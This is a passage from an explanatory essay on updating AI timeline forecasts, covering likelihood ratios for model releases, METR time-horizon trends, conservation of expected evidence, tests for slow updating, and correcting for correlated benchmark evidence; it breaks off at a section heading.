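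The same data could also have raised the probability of automation by 2033, because they made a fast, steady trend more credible and a leveling off soon after GPT-4 less likely. Greenblatt found this argument reasonable but thought the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed it. A forecaster who had started 2025 with more probability on a plateau could have raised the 2033 estimate in response to the same data.

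A reader asked in the comments at Redwood Research whether this was too large an update on one model. OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to match its competitors as cheaply as possible, or to avoid alarming the public, while it kept developing better models. If so, a modest GPT-5 was likely even if progress was fast, and its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Greenblatt replied that most of the update did not come from GPT-5. He had used the release as an occasion to write up what had changed over the year, and he said a title about 2025 as a whole might have been more accurate.

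Greenblatt's earlier forecast supports this reply. According to a comment in tdko's thread, Greenblatt had predicted a horizon of about 2 hours 45 minutes, 15 minutes short of twice o3's. GPT-5's measured horizon was somewhat lower, but it rises to 2 hours 41 minutes excluding failures caused by faults in the tasks. So the model was close to what Greenblatt expected just before its release, despite the public disappointment with it. The larger surprise was that GPT-5 fell almost two doublings short of the 8-hour horizon that had seemed possible, a gap that had opened up over several months.

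Greenblatt also relied heavily on one measure, time horizons. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version called them the best data available for extrapolation, but warned that they were a single data set and might not mean what people thought.

By April 2026 Greenblatt had reversed direction, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. Greenblatt had come to expect much stronger performance on very large software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check, and described these probabilities as unstable. The reversal does not prove that the August update was wrong, because the later evidence was different.

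### Which trend a release matches

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 that month, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. One of their reasons was that new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Anyone who already trusted that trend would have expected models like these. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both used a median doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

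Part of that change came from a new measurement method. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days under the older method. A forecaster who relied on the older figure had a reason to update even without a new release.

A release can also match two trends at once. In November 2025, METR described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an "on-trend improvement", with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The result fell between the predictions of a 7-month and a 4-month doubling time, and within the 95% interval of both, so it did little to distinguish between them. The difference matters for timelines because ten doublings take almost six years at the slower rate and a little over three at the faster one.

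The model improved on GPT-5 by only 18% in fifteen weeks, which on its own would imply a doubling time of about 14 months. METR was judging how close the model was to the trend line, and a model can be close to the line after a small improvement if its predecessor was above it.

A large jump can follow soon after an on-trend release. After testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, assuming no break in the trend. Three months later, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, close to that worst case, although the estimate was very uncertain and used a newer method.

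The likelihoods in the worked example also assume that a slowdown or an acceleration would already be visible. Some accounts of fast progress place most of the acceleration in the future. In *AI 2027*'s timelines model, the time horizon can grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. tdko argued that GPT-5's short 80% horizon was strong evidence against this, because the model's published curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. One of the model's authors replied that the curve was a simplified version and GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central path to very short timelines. The estimate of GPT-5's 80% horizon was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8 to 65 minutes.

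If most of an acceleration is still to come, an on-trend release today might have a probability of 0.6 under the acceleration hypothesis, up from 0.3 in the example. The forecaster who began at 30/50/20 would then raise the probability of acceleration from 20% to 23%. A future slowdown is just as hard to rule out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no evidence that growth is slowing, but explains that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first. On-trend releases are therefore better evidence against changes that should already have happened than against those that may happen later.

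It has also become harder to tell whether a release is on trend. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model beyond that point could get a similar result whether progress was steady or accelerating.

### Time passing without arrival

By the time a new model comes out, some time has also passed without the milestone arriving. How much this matters depends on the shape of the forecast. If a forecaster is certain that the milestone has a 7% chance of arriving each year, the median is always between nine and ten years away, so each year without arrival pushes the median date one year further into the future.

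A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance should also lower it after each failure. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, calculated by how much. The approach deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. In its simplest version, it treats every year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as an attempt that could have produced AGI. The chance of success next year is then

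v / (v/p + n)

where p is the chance of success in the very first year, n is the number of failed years, and v is a number of "virtual successes", which expresses how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which p is 1/100. After 100 failed years, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

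Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for such problems, sets p at 50%. Under that rule, the founders of the field should have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson considered this far too high and derived lower values from the history of other ambitious technologies. With p at 1/300 and one virtual success, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Other versions count growth in research effort or computing power as attempts. Davidson's weighted average across versions was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

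Long failure is weak evidence in this framework. With p at 1/300, 65 failed years lower the yearly chance only to 1/365. Davidson concluded that a forecaster whose probability for 2036 was below about 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or must be relying on evidence outside the framework. The median date still moves faster than it would with a constant yearly chance, because with one virtual success each failed year adds a year to the median wait, which makes the median date two years later.

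A year without AGI is stronger evidence in the versions based on inputs, because it can contain many failed attempts. If each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest AI system is one attempt, a year in which that computing power doubles contains about 70. With more attempts, AGI is also more likely to arrive that year.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking* called the framework useless because there is no clear first attempt at AGI to which one could assign a sensible probability. Epoch AI reports a more practical weakness, which Davidson acknowledged. The method leaves out evidence of how close current systems are to AGI, which is the kind of evidence new releases provide.

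Waiting has a very different effect on forecasts that extrapolate a trend. If Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time holds for a year, the forecast date for an 80% time horizon of one month will not have moved, and it will be three years away instead of four. The extrapolation ruled out reaching that horizon during the year, so not reaching it is no surprise. The date would have slipped without the expected improvement, so the on-trend releases keep it in place.

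Most forecasts combine a trend with some chance of an early surprise. Suppose a forecaster gave probability P to an event happening before a chosen date, including probability h that it would happen in the year that just ended. If it didn't happen that year, the odds of it happening before the date are multiplied by (P − h)/P. An on-trend release more than offsets this drop only if its likelihood ratio in favour of the event happening before the date is greater than P/(P − h).

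The forecaster who expected a slowdown gave a 19% chance of arrival by 2030. If two of those percentage points were for the past year, which passed without arrival, the release needs a ratio of 19/17, or 1.12, to keep the probability at 19%. Its actual ratio is also about 1.12, so the probability stays about the same. For arrival by 2040, which had a probability of 51%, the required ratio is only 1.04 and the actual one is 1.72, so the probability clearly rises. For the forecaster who expected acceleration, the release and the year without arrival both lower the probability of arrival by 2030.

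The passage of time explains little of Greenblatt's update in 2025. If the 25% for arrival before 2029 had been spread evenly over the four years, almost eight months without arrival would have reduced it to about 22%. It was probably concentrated in the later years, which would make the reduction smaller. Most of the drop to 15% must have come from what that year's models could and could not do.

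## How much total movement a consistent forecaster should expect

A forecaster can check a series of updates without knowing the right likelihood ratio for each one. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Forecasters call this rule conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving before 2030 and is waiting for a new model. There is a 25% chance the model will be a big jump, which would raise the forecast to 45%. If it isn't, the forecast has to fall to 25%, because a quarter of 45 plus three quarters of 25 is 30. If the forecaster would instead stay at 30% without a big jump, the average future forecast would be almost 34%, and that should already be today's forecast. Anyone who treats impressive releases as evidence for short timelines must therefore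 treat unimpressive ones as evidence against them.

### Carlsmith on foreseeable updates

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith applies this rule to the probability of an AI catastrophe. He noticed that people became much more worried after trying a new model, and thought that anyone who could foresee this reaction should already be more worried. The argument applies to any probability, including the probability that a milestone arrives by a given date.

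In one of his examples, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today has to be 42%. If they say 10% because GPT-6 still feels remote, they are leaving out an increase they already expect.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed. He realised he expected to be much more worried than that if he ever faced them, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

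The rule also limits how far a forecaster can expect a probability to rise. The chance that it will ever grow x-fold is at most 1 in x, since a higher chance would by itself push the average above today's probability. Someone who gives a milestone a 2% chance of arriving before 2030 can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 20%. Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the end of 2028 nearly doubled between August 2025 and April 2026. In August, a consistent forecaster could have given such a rise up to about a 50% chance, so the reversal is not a sign of inconsistency.

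Forecasters should not adjust today's forecast to match a future overreaction they can foresee. People who are afraid of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but Carlsmith points out that this gives them no reason to raise their estimate now. Likewise, a forecaster who expects to get carried away by the next model should plan to discount the excitement. Carlsmith also warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. If 1% was too low, the forecaster should correct it, no matter how unlikely the old forecast made a large change.

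### Movement and uncertainty

The averaging rule also constrains how much total movement to expect from a forecast. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They prove that over any period, a consistent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

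The proof is short. If a probability changes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q must equal p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average, whatever kind of news caused the change.

No uncertainty remains once a question has an answer, so the expected movement from start to finish is the starting value of p(1 − p). A forecaster at 30% should expect the squared changes in the forecast to add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A move of ten points contributes 0.01 and a move of one point contributes 0.0001, so 0.21 corresponds to 21 moves of ten points or 2,100 moves of one point. If all the news comes at once, the forecast has a 30% chance of jumping to 100%, for a movement of 0.49, and a 70% chance of dropping to zero, for a movement of 0.09, so the average is again 0.21.

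Individual paths can differ greatly from the average. A forecaster who starts at 30% and moves in ten-point steps, with up and down equally likely, has a one-in-eight chance of reaching zero in three moves.

The theorem also covers an arrival distribution, if one adds up movement and uncertainty across the possible answers. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt's three probabilities for full automation (25%, 25% and 50%) had a total uncertainty of 0.625. The August update changed them by ten, five and five percentage points, a movement of 0.015. That is 2.4% of the expected movement by the end of 2032, when it will be clear which of the three answers was right. Reaching the expected total would take a revision of this size about every ten weeks for eight years.

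In the simple cases that Augenblick and Rabin analyse, people who overreact to evidence show too much movement for the uncertainty they resolve, and people who underreact show too little. But a single forecast can rarely reveal either bias. Under one of the paper's bounds, a forecast that starts at 30% would need movement of about 2.5, twelve times the expected amount, before one could reject consistency with 95% confidence. Low movement can't prove underreaction, however low it is, because a consistent forecast can move towards the right answer in tiny steps.

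The main test works on many forecasts at once, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement is at least 3. A consistent forecaster who starts each question at 30% would need about fifteen settled questions to reach that total. Economists have larger data sets for other subjects, including the betting and financial markets that Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) studied in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

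### How often a forecast should change

Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, estimates how often beliefs about AI should change. A forecast that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time needs 2,500 moves on average to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that means four or five moves a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice because some news causes much larger moves, but still thinks an ideal market price should move by a point in about half of all weeks.

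One reader's estimate often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, a consistent forecaster would expect about 100 changes of that size, or slightly less than one a month over ten years. The reader concluded that they were updating too much.

Another reader objected that Kwa's choice of one-point steps was arbitrary, because the averaging rule doesn't limit the size of individual steps. Lawrence, who also replied to Kwa, gave an extreme example. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, with no chance afterwards. Each quiet week then lowers the forecast by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and the only large change would be the jump to 100% if the catastrophe happened. The expected movement is still 0.25, but almost all of it comes from that possible jump.

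Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that some reasonable models produce a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. Kwa thinks AI supplies enough evidence for frequent small updates, while Lawrence is unsure whether most people should make them. They note that the best forecasters make many small updates, and that rounding these off makes short-term forecasts less accurate. But they advise against trying to update every week.

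Lawrence's extreme example is a poor fit for AI timelines, because new releases and benchmark scores come out regularly. A forecast that stays the same for a year and then jumps by twenty points probably reflects a year of inattention. The movement test wouldn't necessarily detect this, because a forecaster who misses some evidence but responds correctly to the rest still satisfies the theorem.

### Forecasts that drift in one direction

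The averaging rule applies only to the average of a forecaster's possible updates, so a good forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. They have a 99% chance of moving up by one point and a 1% chance of moving down by 99. People often take the rule to mean that good forecasters can't predict the direction of their next update, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* repeats this mistake.

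Gregory Lewis argues that rational forecasts often drift steadily in one direction because a small change in that direction is likely and a large change in the other is unlikely. This is common when the question is whether something will happen by a certain date. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving within five years, and the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't already. After one month, there is a 99.4% chance that it hasn't arrived, which lowers the forecast to 29.6%, and a 0.6% chance that it has, which raises the forecast to 100%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 30%.

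If the event hasn't arrived, the forecast falls to 25% after one year, 19% after two, 13% after three and 7% after four. Seven out of ten such forecasts will fall sixty months in a row, and every revision will be correct. Each of these seven has a total movement of less than 0.002. For the other three, the jump when the event arrives brings total movement to about 0.7 on average, so the overall average is still 0.21.

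Forecasts can also drift without a deadline. Lewis imagines a forecaster who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. The reasons for favouring Macron are also reasons to expect the next piece of news to be good for him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%.

A run of updates in one direction can be a sign that a forecaster is updating too slowly, but a sound forecast can produce one too. If a forecaster thinks that AI progress will probably stay fast but could stall for decades, they should expect their timelines to shorten a little in most years and to lengthen a lot if progress stalls. This weakens the complaint that forecasters should have made their timelines shorter to begin with because timelines "always shorten".

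In a similar case from Carlsmith, passengers in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that it will kill them if it exists, so their risk of death is 8%. They know they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

The deadline effect lengthens timelines, so it can't explain why they shorten. Only new evidence can shorten them, but hindsight can make a run of such evidence look more predictable than it was. There is only one history of AI, and if a milestone arrives early, most forecasts will have moved towards earlier dates along the way.

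Timelines have also lengthened at times. The company FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters it tracked moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, but that only Todd did so during 2025 itself. Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community were among those who moved later that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 then moved earlier.

Forecasters who notice a run of updates in the same direction can check whether their possible next updates balance. If there is an 80% chance that the next model will raise the probability of arrival before 2030 by three points, the forecast must fall by an average of twelve points in the other 20% of cases. A forecaster who can't think of a result that would justify such a fall should raise the probability now. This check is safer than jumping to where the run seems to be heading. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update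 all the way”* warned that the run may overshoot, and jumping ahead would then take the forecaster further from the truth.

### Why median dates are different

The averaging rule does not apply to a median arrival date. Suppose a forecaster gives 48% to arrival in 2030 and 52% to arrival in 2050, so the median is 2050. New evidence has a 90% chance of raising the probability of 2030 to 52% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 12%. The average future probability of 2030 is still 48%, as the rule requires. But the median has a 90% chance of moving to 2030, so the average future median is 2032, eighteen years earlier than today's.

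In a realistic distribution, the median would move more smoothly, but it could still drift. For example, if the chance of arrival is a constant 7% each year, the median moves one year later with every year that passes without arrival. Even counting the 7% chance of arrival, the forecaster should expect the median to move about four months later per year on average. This happens because the median is not a linear function, a point that a commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* raised about a different puzzle. The median of an average of several distributions can differ from the average of their medians.

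A mean date does follow the rule. In the 7% example, the mean is about fourteen years away, and the small chance of arrival this year exactly offsets the likely one-year delay. But a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean date.

If the mean of a forecaster's distribution exists, Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected sum of squared revisions to it equals the variance at the start. A forecaster whose distribution has a standard deviation of ten years should expect squared revisions that add up to 100, such as four revisions of five years each. Without information about the spread, any sequence of means could come from a consistent forecaster. Large swings in Metaculus medians are therefore weak evidence of overreaction by themselves. The probability of arrival by a fixed date is easier to check.

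### Nordhaus's test for slow updating

The economist William Nordhaus developed a test of whether forecasters absorb news too slowly. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasons that if a forecast already reflects all the available information, its next revision should be uncorrelated with its past revisions. Researchers usually test this by estimating b in the equation

this revision = b × previous revision + error

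If b is positive, upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, as they would if forecasters spread their response to news over several rounds. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. In an earlier study of about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) also found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, which would fit a reluctance to make large, rapid changes that might look inconsistent.

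Later results are more mixed. In *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011) report estimates of b that mostly lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and show that the sign of b alone does not reveal whether forecasters underreact or overreact. The estimates may also depend on whether the forecasts are individual or pooled. In the studies they review, pooled forecasts of economic growth had an average b of 0.31 across twelve countries, while individual forecasts from the same survey organisation averaged 0.09 across seven. A pooled forecast can seem slow to respond to news because its members respond to the same news at different times.

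A test for correlation between successive revisions can also miss underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave every piece of evidence somewhat too little weight. With 100 forecast histories, their movement test detected the bias 63% of the time, while the correlation test detected it only 14% of the time. Underweighting each piece of evidence makes revisions smaller but doesn't necessarily make them correlated.

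Testing AI timelines this way would require the same people to forecast the same event many times, preferably at regular intervals. A forecaster who predicts a year's economic growth every month for two years produces 24 forecasts and 23 revisions. The record for AI is much sparser. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, 2029 in both August 2021 and early 2022, and 2027 in December 2022. These six dates give only five revisions, one of them zero, at irregular intervals. They are also medians, and the project inferred some of them from probabilities for milestones with different definitions.

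The test would also need questions on which the milestone arrived. Before arrival, a record of deadline forecasts may contain many small reductions and none of the jumps that balance them, which could make sound forecasts look as if they update too slowly. Group forecasts can also move just because different people are taking part, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* notes.

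When there are too few forecasts of one event, economists can pool forecasts of several events, as Clements (1997) does in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*. For AI, this would mean combining forecasts on many questions about shorter-term milestones. Pooling different people's forecasts of the same event helps less, because they all react to the same news.

Lifland and colleagues intend to update their forecasts regularly, which would provide a more suitable series. At one update per quarter, 24 forecasts would take almost six years. The test would need about 85 pairs of successive revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting those from one person would take more than twenty years of quarterly forecasts, and Lifland and colleagues expect SAR to arrive long before then.

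## Counting several results from one source as separate evidence

News about an AI development often repeats one fact many times. When an AI company launches a model, it usually publishes benchmark scores and demonstrations together, and people who had early access add their praise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that Google's launch of Gemini 3 included a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. If a forecaster gave each score a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of short timelines and multiplied them, the combined ratio would exceed 500,000, which is far more evidence than a single launch can provide. All nineteen scores depend on how capable one model is, so most of them repeat what the first few showed.

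Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. Otherwise the forecaster has to judge the second result in light of the first:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

A model that has just set a record on one coding test will probably set one on a similar test, whether the milestone is near or far. Given the first record, the second therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

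### Correcting for correlation

There is a simple correction for results that behave like normally distributed measurements with equal variance. It assumes that every pair has the same correlation, ρ, and that the hypotheses differ only in how high they predict the scores will be. The forecaster adds up the logarithms of the n likelihood ratios as if the results were independent, and then divides:

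corrected log ratio = sum of log ratios ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The divisor accounts for the noise the results share. The average of n correlated measurements has 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance of the average of n independent ones, so the log ratio shrinks by the same factor. The divisor is 1 when ρ is 0, which leaves the log ratio unchanged, and rises to n when ρ is 1, so that n copies of a result count as one.

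Suppose six benchmarks each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and a correlation of 0.8 with one another. Multiplying the ratios as if the benchmarks were independent gives 2⁶, or 64. The divisor that corrects for the correlation is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5, so the corrected total is the fifth root of 64, or about 2.3. A forecaster who began at 20% should move to 36%, but the uncorrected total would take them to 94%.

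With nineteen benchmarks, the corrected ratio is only 2.35, and adding more could not raise it above 2.38. Further tests measure the model's general ability more precisely, but even perfect knowledge of one model's ability is limited evidence about when a milestone will arrive.

This formula uses the correlation that remains once we assume a hypothesis is true. Across models released over several years, scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate strongly because newer models do better on both. A forecaster who already expected that trend needs to know how strongly beating it on one benchmark correlates with beating it on another, and that correlation is usually lower.

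### The common factor in benchmark scores

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some pairs had only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

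The most detailed recent analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of the benchmarks studied. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. Removing the effect of release date lowered this to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true drop could be zero. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The two findings are not independent, because both analyses took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

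Zhu also cites an earlier study by Ryan Kearns that used a different leaderboard. Adjusting for how scores rise with model scale lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. At 0.48, the six benchmarks in the example would have a combined ratio of 3.4. A correlation of 0.8 may therefore be too high for judging a new release, but even at 0.48 the combined ratio is far below 64.

A result that the common factor doesn't predict is much stronger evidence than one it does. Five of the benchmarks in the example have a combined ratio of 2.28. Adding a sixth of the same kind raises it to 2.30, while adding an equally strong but unrelated result raises it to about 4.6. A forecaster can therefore predict a benchmark's score from the others and count only the difference between the predicted and actual scores as new evidence. Zhu tested how large these differences are for benchmarks based on paid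 professional work and multi-step tool use. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in these benchmarks, and a model with several factors explained 81%. The model with several factors did better only with linear prediction methods, although those methods also fitted best.

Epoch AI found a hint of a second factor, called "Claudiness", in the data behind its index. Models that score high on it, most of them Anthropic's, are good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The factor was only borderline significant, but it bears on why benchmark scores rise together. They may do so because a single underlying ability drives them all, or because developers work on each skill separately and have enough money to improve them all at once. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding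 hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

If the second explanation is right, nineteen records may reflect nineteen separate investments, and they are poor evidence about skills that nobody has trained. This matters most for a milestone like TED-AI, which covers almost every kind of cognitive work. Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that they have not seen in training. A high score would be evidence of broad ability that another coding record could not provide. But outsiders would have difficulty choosing such a test because they don't know what the training data contained.

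### Experiments on correlation neglect

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for a shared source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake even when they know how their pieces of information are related. Subjects had to estimate an unknown number, such as the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first estimate and three reports, each of which averaged the first estimate with one of the others. These subjects could work out the original estimates, but anyone who just averaged the four figures they saw gave the first estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

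In one round of a follow-up version, the four estimates were 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. Subjects with overlapping reports saw 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, which average 442. Their median answer was 208.5, compared with 75 in the other group.

The main experiment had 47 subjects in each group, and every subject did ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann scored the answers on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is complete neglect of the overlap. The median was 0.68 for subjects with overlapping reports and 0.05 for the others. Tripling the payments in a further experiment hardly changed this, and subjects did not improve over the rounds. Individual subjects differed widely. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of subject, in which about 17% belonged to a type that was almost free of the error and the rest had an average score of 0.79.

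In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) found that subjects made the same error when they predicted economic growth from real news reports instead of abstract numbers. The error also produced price bubbles in experimental markets.

In a simpler version of the task in the same research, however, the median score fell to 0.00, although individual answers still varied widely. Directing subjects' attention to the correlation also had a large effect. Many people therefore seem able to correct for a shared source once they notice it. Noticing is harder for AI forecasters than it was for these subjects, because nobody tells them which reports overlap.

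### Tracing a forecast to its sources

On 5 November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. The next day, Lorica (2026) called the central finding significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Bot Mutiny published a summary. On 10 November the AI Futures Project used the estimate to forecast SAR in 2027, and on 18 November Mowshowitz discussed that forecast and other people's revisions. None of the four measured the acceleration again, though someone who read them all might feel that four sources had confirmed it. Even the review of Anthropic's risk report that METR published on the same day as its estimate drew on the same access to the company.

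To trace such a chain, a forecaster can list the data behind each forecast and ask which forecasts would change if one item turned out to be wrong. Apart from a toy model by Davidson, the methods that Lifland and colleagues compared in November come down to three main inputs:

| Input | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate and the benchmark trend behind it | Filtered model, research taste, uplift per ECI point |
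| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Labour uplift, one version of uplift per ECI point |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Automation levels |

The filtered model and the research taste method are even more closely related than the table suggests, because Lifland and colleagues used the filtered model to judge which parameter values were plausible in the research taste method. If Anthropic's benchmark scores exaggerated the acceleration, both forecasts would move later. The automation data would be unaffected, but they also come from Anthropic.

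Overlap is sometimes harder to see. Tadepalli reports that his first article on METR's findings and Cotra's article both used the same informal polls, in which Anthropic staff used Slack emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. The twelvefold figure Cotra cited came from these polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Both articles concluded that AI's help to researchers could account for the whole acceleration, but because they shared a source, their agreement was not evidence that the polls were accurate.

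Both articles also assumed that the computing power available for experiments had grown at its usual rate. Tadepalli now doubts this, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In a model by Greenblatt, twice the expected computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. If computing power grew faster than usual, both articles gave AI too much credit, so a shared assumption can make two results wrong in the same way, just as shared data can.

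Tadepalli then looked for a measurement from elsewhere. OpenAI had asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. From the median answers, 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, Tadepalli calculated that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. This figure leaves out whatever speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 12. But it comes from different people answering a different question at another company, so unlike another commentary on METR, it can serve as an independent check on METR's account.

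Sceptical arguments can share sources too. Naam and Tadepalli both rely on figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance in their own research, so a forecaster should not treat their articles as two fully separate reasons to expect longer timelines.

A second person's reading of the same report still has some value. Mowshowitz considered much the same evidence as the AI Futures Project but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the project thought it likely. Their disagreement shows how much the conclusion depends on judgement, and a careful reader may find a mistake that others missed. But adding more readers cannot correct an error in data that they all take from METR. If they also copy one another's probabilities, as new Metaculus users may do when they see the community prediction, their judgements are no longer separate either.

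### Discarding evidence that is partly new

A forecaster who looks for shared sources can make the opposite error and dismiss a second result because it has something in common with the first. Suppose an AI system proves a long-standing mathematical conjecture, and in the same month a separate study finds that AI has made ordinary programming much faster. The same model may be behind both results, but each has weaknesses as evidence that don't affect the other. The proof could be one success among hundreds of attempts, on a type of problem that happens to suit AI. The study could depend on programmers who overestimate the time they save.

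If two results each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and their correlation is 0.3, the corrected combined ratio is 5.4. Multiplying the ratios gives 9, and ignoring the second result gives 3. A forecaster who started at 30% should move to 70%. Double counting would take them to 79%, and discarding the second result would take them to only 56%, a larger error. Under this formula, discarding one of two equally strong results is a larger error on the log scale than double counting if their correlation is below one third, and a smaller one if it is above.

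The AI Futures Project has looked for less correlated evidence. Its original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much progress AC would require. In August, Lifland and colleagues described huge weaknesses in this method, including that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. They added a method based on AI companies' revenue alongside the one based on programmers' speed-up. Revenue has its own problems, but it does not depend on how METR chooses or times its tasks.

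METR's later work on public models is another partly independent source. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues used METR's own evaluations and reported rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research. Errors in Anthropic's earlier benchmark scores may have distorted the 5 November estimate, but they would not have affected these evaluations. However, METR produced both reports, and tests of public models can't establish how much of the acceleration inside Anthropic is due to AI. A forecaster who had already moved on the first report therefore had reason to become more confident that progress was fast, but little reason to revise their estimate of AI's contribution to it.

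## Refitting a capability trend after a new data point

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend usually plot the logarithm of a capability measure against release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, and extending the line gives an arrival date. Each new model adds a point, and the newest point affects the slope more than most others because it is at the end of the date range.

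Statisticians measure this pull by a point's leverage, the amount by which the fitted line rises at that point's date when the point itself rises by one unit:

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of points, x is the date of the point in question, x̄ is the average date, and the sum is over all the points. If the points are evenly spaced, the newest has a leverage of (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1)), which is 0.35 for ten points. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, so the average for ten points is 0.2. The two middle points have a leverage of 0.10 each.

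### What one strong model does to an arrival date

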